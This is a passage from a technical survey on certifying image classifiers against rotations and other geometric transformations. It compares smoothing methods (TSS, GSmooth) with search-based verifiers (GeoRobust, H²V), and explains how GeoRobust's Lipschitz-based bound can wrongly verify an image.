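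Li and colleagues used TSS to certify 30.4% of the images on ImageNet against rotations of up to 30 degrees. The largest deterministic results, on TinyImageNet, certify 18% against rotations of up to 5 degrees. But TSS certifies a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image, rather than the network itself. Like the deterministic methods, it also computes its certificate from the clean image, and Fischer and colleagues object that a defence can't rely on having that image.

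A later smoothing method, GSmooth (2022), uses a small network to imitate the transformation. Its published rate for 10-degree rotations of CIFAR-10 images is 65.6%, compared with 70.6% for TSS. Papers on deterministic certification from 2025 and 2026 mostly mention smoothing as an alternative they don't pursue. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues mention it in one sentence, citing TSS and a 2021 method for image segmentation, and reject both because neither gives the deterministic guarantees they need.

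### Searching a large network as a black box

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a different method for large networks. The program leaves the original network unchanged and searches for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling that gives the lowest margin. It needs neither an enclosure of the images nor access to the network's weights.

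The search is a version of DIRECT, an optimisation algorithm from 1993:

1. Treat the parameter range as a box and compute the margin at its centre.
2. Cut the box into thirds along its longest sides and compute the margin at the new centres.
3. Choose the boxes that could contain the lowest margin, favouring those that are large or already have a low value at the centre.
4. Cut these up and repeat until the budget runs out or the boxes reach a minimum size.

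Many of these margins can be computed in one batch, so the search is fast. For ResNet-50, a standard photograph classifier, it took 2.4 seconds per image with one parameter and 4.5 seconds with four. Wang and colleagues quote 1,201 seconds for TSS with one parameter on the same kind of network.

When the search stops, GeoRobust estimates how much lower the true minimum could be than the lowest margin it has found. It multiplies the steepest slope between any two of its test points by the distance from the centre of the best box to its edge. It then subtracts the product from the lowest margin and, if the result is positive, counts the image as verified.

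The table compares verified rates under rotation with a fine grid search. Wang and colleagues took the DistSPT and TSS figures from earlier papers and ran GeoRobust on the networks that Li and colleagues had trained.

| Images | Largest rotation | DistSPT | TSS | GeoRobust | Grid search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 50° | 82% | 97.4% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10° | 37% | 70.6% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
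| CIFAR-10 | 30° | 22% | 63.6% | 66.4% | 66.4% |

The 22% for DistSPT probably counts only images certified for the full 30 degrees, which would explain why it is so far below the 56% that Fischer and colleagues report. GeoRobust's higher rates don't show that it certifies better, because its result is a different kind of claim. Its agreement with the grid search shows that it is good at finding bad angles, but the grid search also tests only finitely many angles.

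Wang and colleagues then ran GeoRobust on eighteen ImageNet classifiers, allowing combined rotations of up to 20 degrees, scaling by 10% and shifts of about 22 pixels. For Swin, one of the classifiers, the search found no transformation that caused a misclassification on 34.6% of the images, but the estimated bound was positive on only 13.2%. They conclude that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust, though there are large exceptions, such as a classifier with 65 million parameters that was more robust than one with 300 million.

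### What the search assumes

GeoRobust's guarantee requires the margin to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its rate of change is bounded as the transformation parameters vary. Wang and colleagues prove this for the transformation and rely on other work for the networks. The assumption is mild, since any ReLU network satisfies it. If it holds, the search will eventually find the lowest margin, but the number of steps depends on the Lipschitz constant, which is unknown.

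If the search stops earlier, the estimated bound also requires that the best box so far contains the true minimum and that the steepest slope in the sample is at least as large as the margin's steepest slope inside that box. Neither condition is guaranteed. The second can fail because the slope between two test points never exceeds the true Lipschitz constant and may be far smaller.

Suppose the margin is 1 at every angle from −30 to 30 degrees, except between 10.0 and 10.1 degrees, where it dips to −1. If GeoRobust is limited to five rounds of cutting boxes, a setting that Wang and colleagues tested, it can try at most 243 angles. These are about a quarter of a degree apart, and the two nearest to the dip are 9.88 and 10.12 degrees. The margin is 1 at every angle tested, so the steepest slope GeoRobust finds is 0 and its estimated bound is 1. It would count the image as verified, although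 the network misclassifies it at 10.05 degrees.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. DeepG avoids this problem because it applies its Lipschitz search only to pixel values, whose slopes it can bound from above.

Cohen and colleagues also set aside what they call "unsound methods", citing only H²V, a search method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. They don't mention GeoRobust, but the objection applies to it too, since both methods rely on an estimated slope limit. H²V searches along a Hilbert curve, a single line that winds through the whole parameter box, which reduces a search over several parameters to a search over one. As it searches, it refines its estimate of the Hölder constant, which takes the place of the Lipschitz constant along such a curve.

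When the conditions that make H²V provably sound don't hold, Zhang and colleagues use heuristics to reduce the risk of missing the worst case. They found no wrong results in tests on problems from the annual verification competition and from SoundnessBench, a collection built to expose false proofs. These tests are good evidence for networks like those in the benchmarks, but weaker evidence for ResNet-152 and the video classifiers that H²V also handles, because it is much harder to find a sound verifier that could catch a mistake on them.
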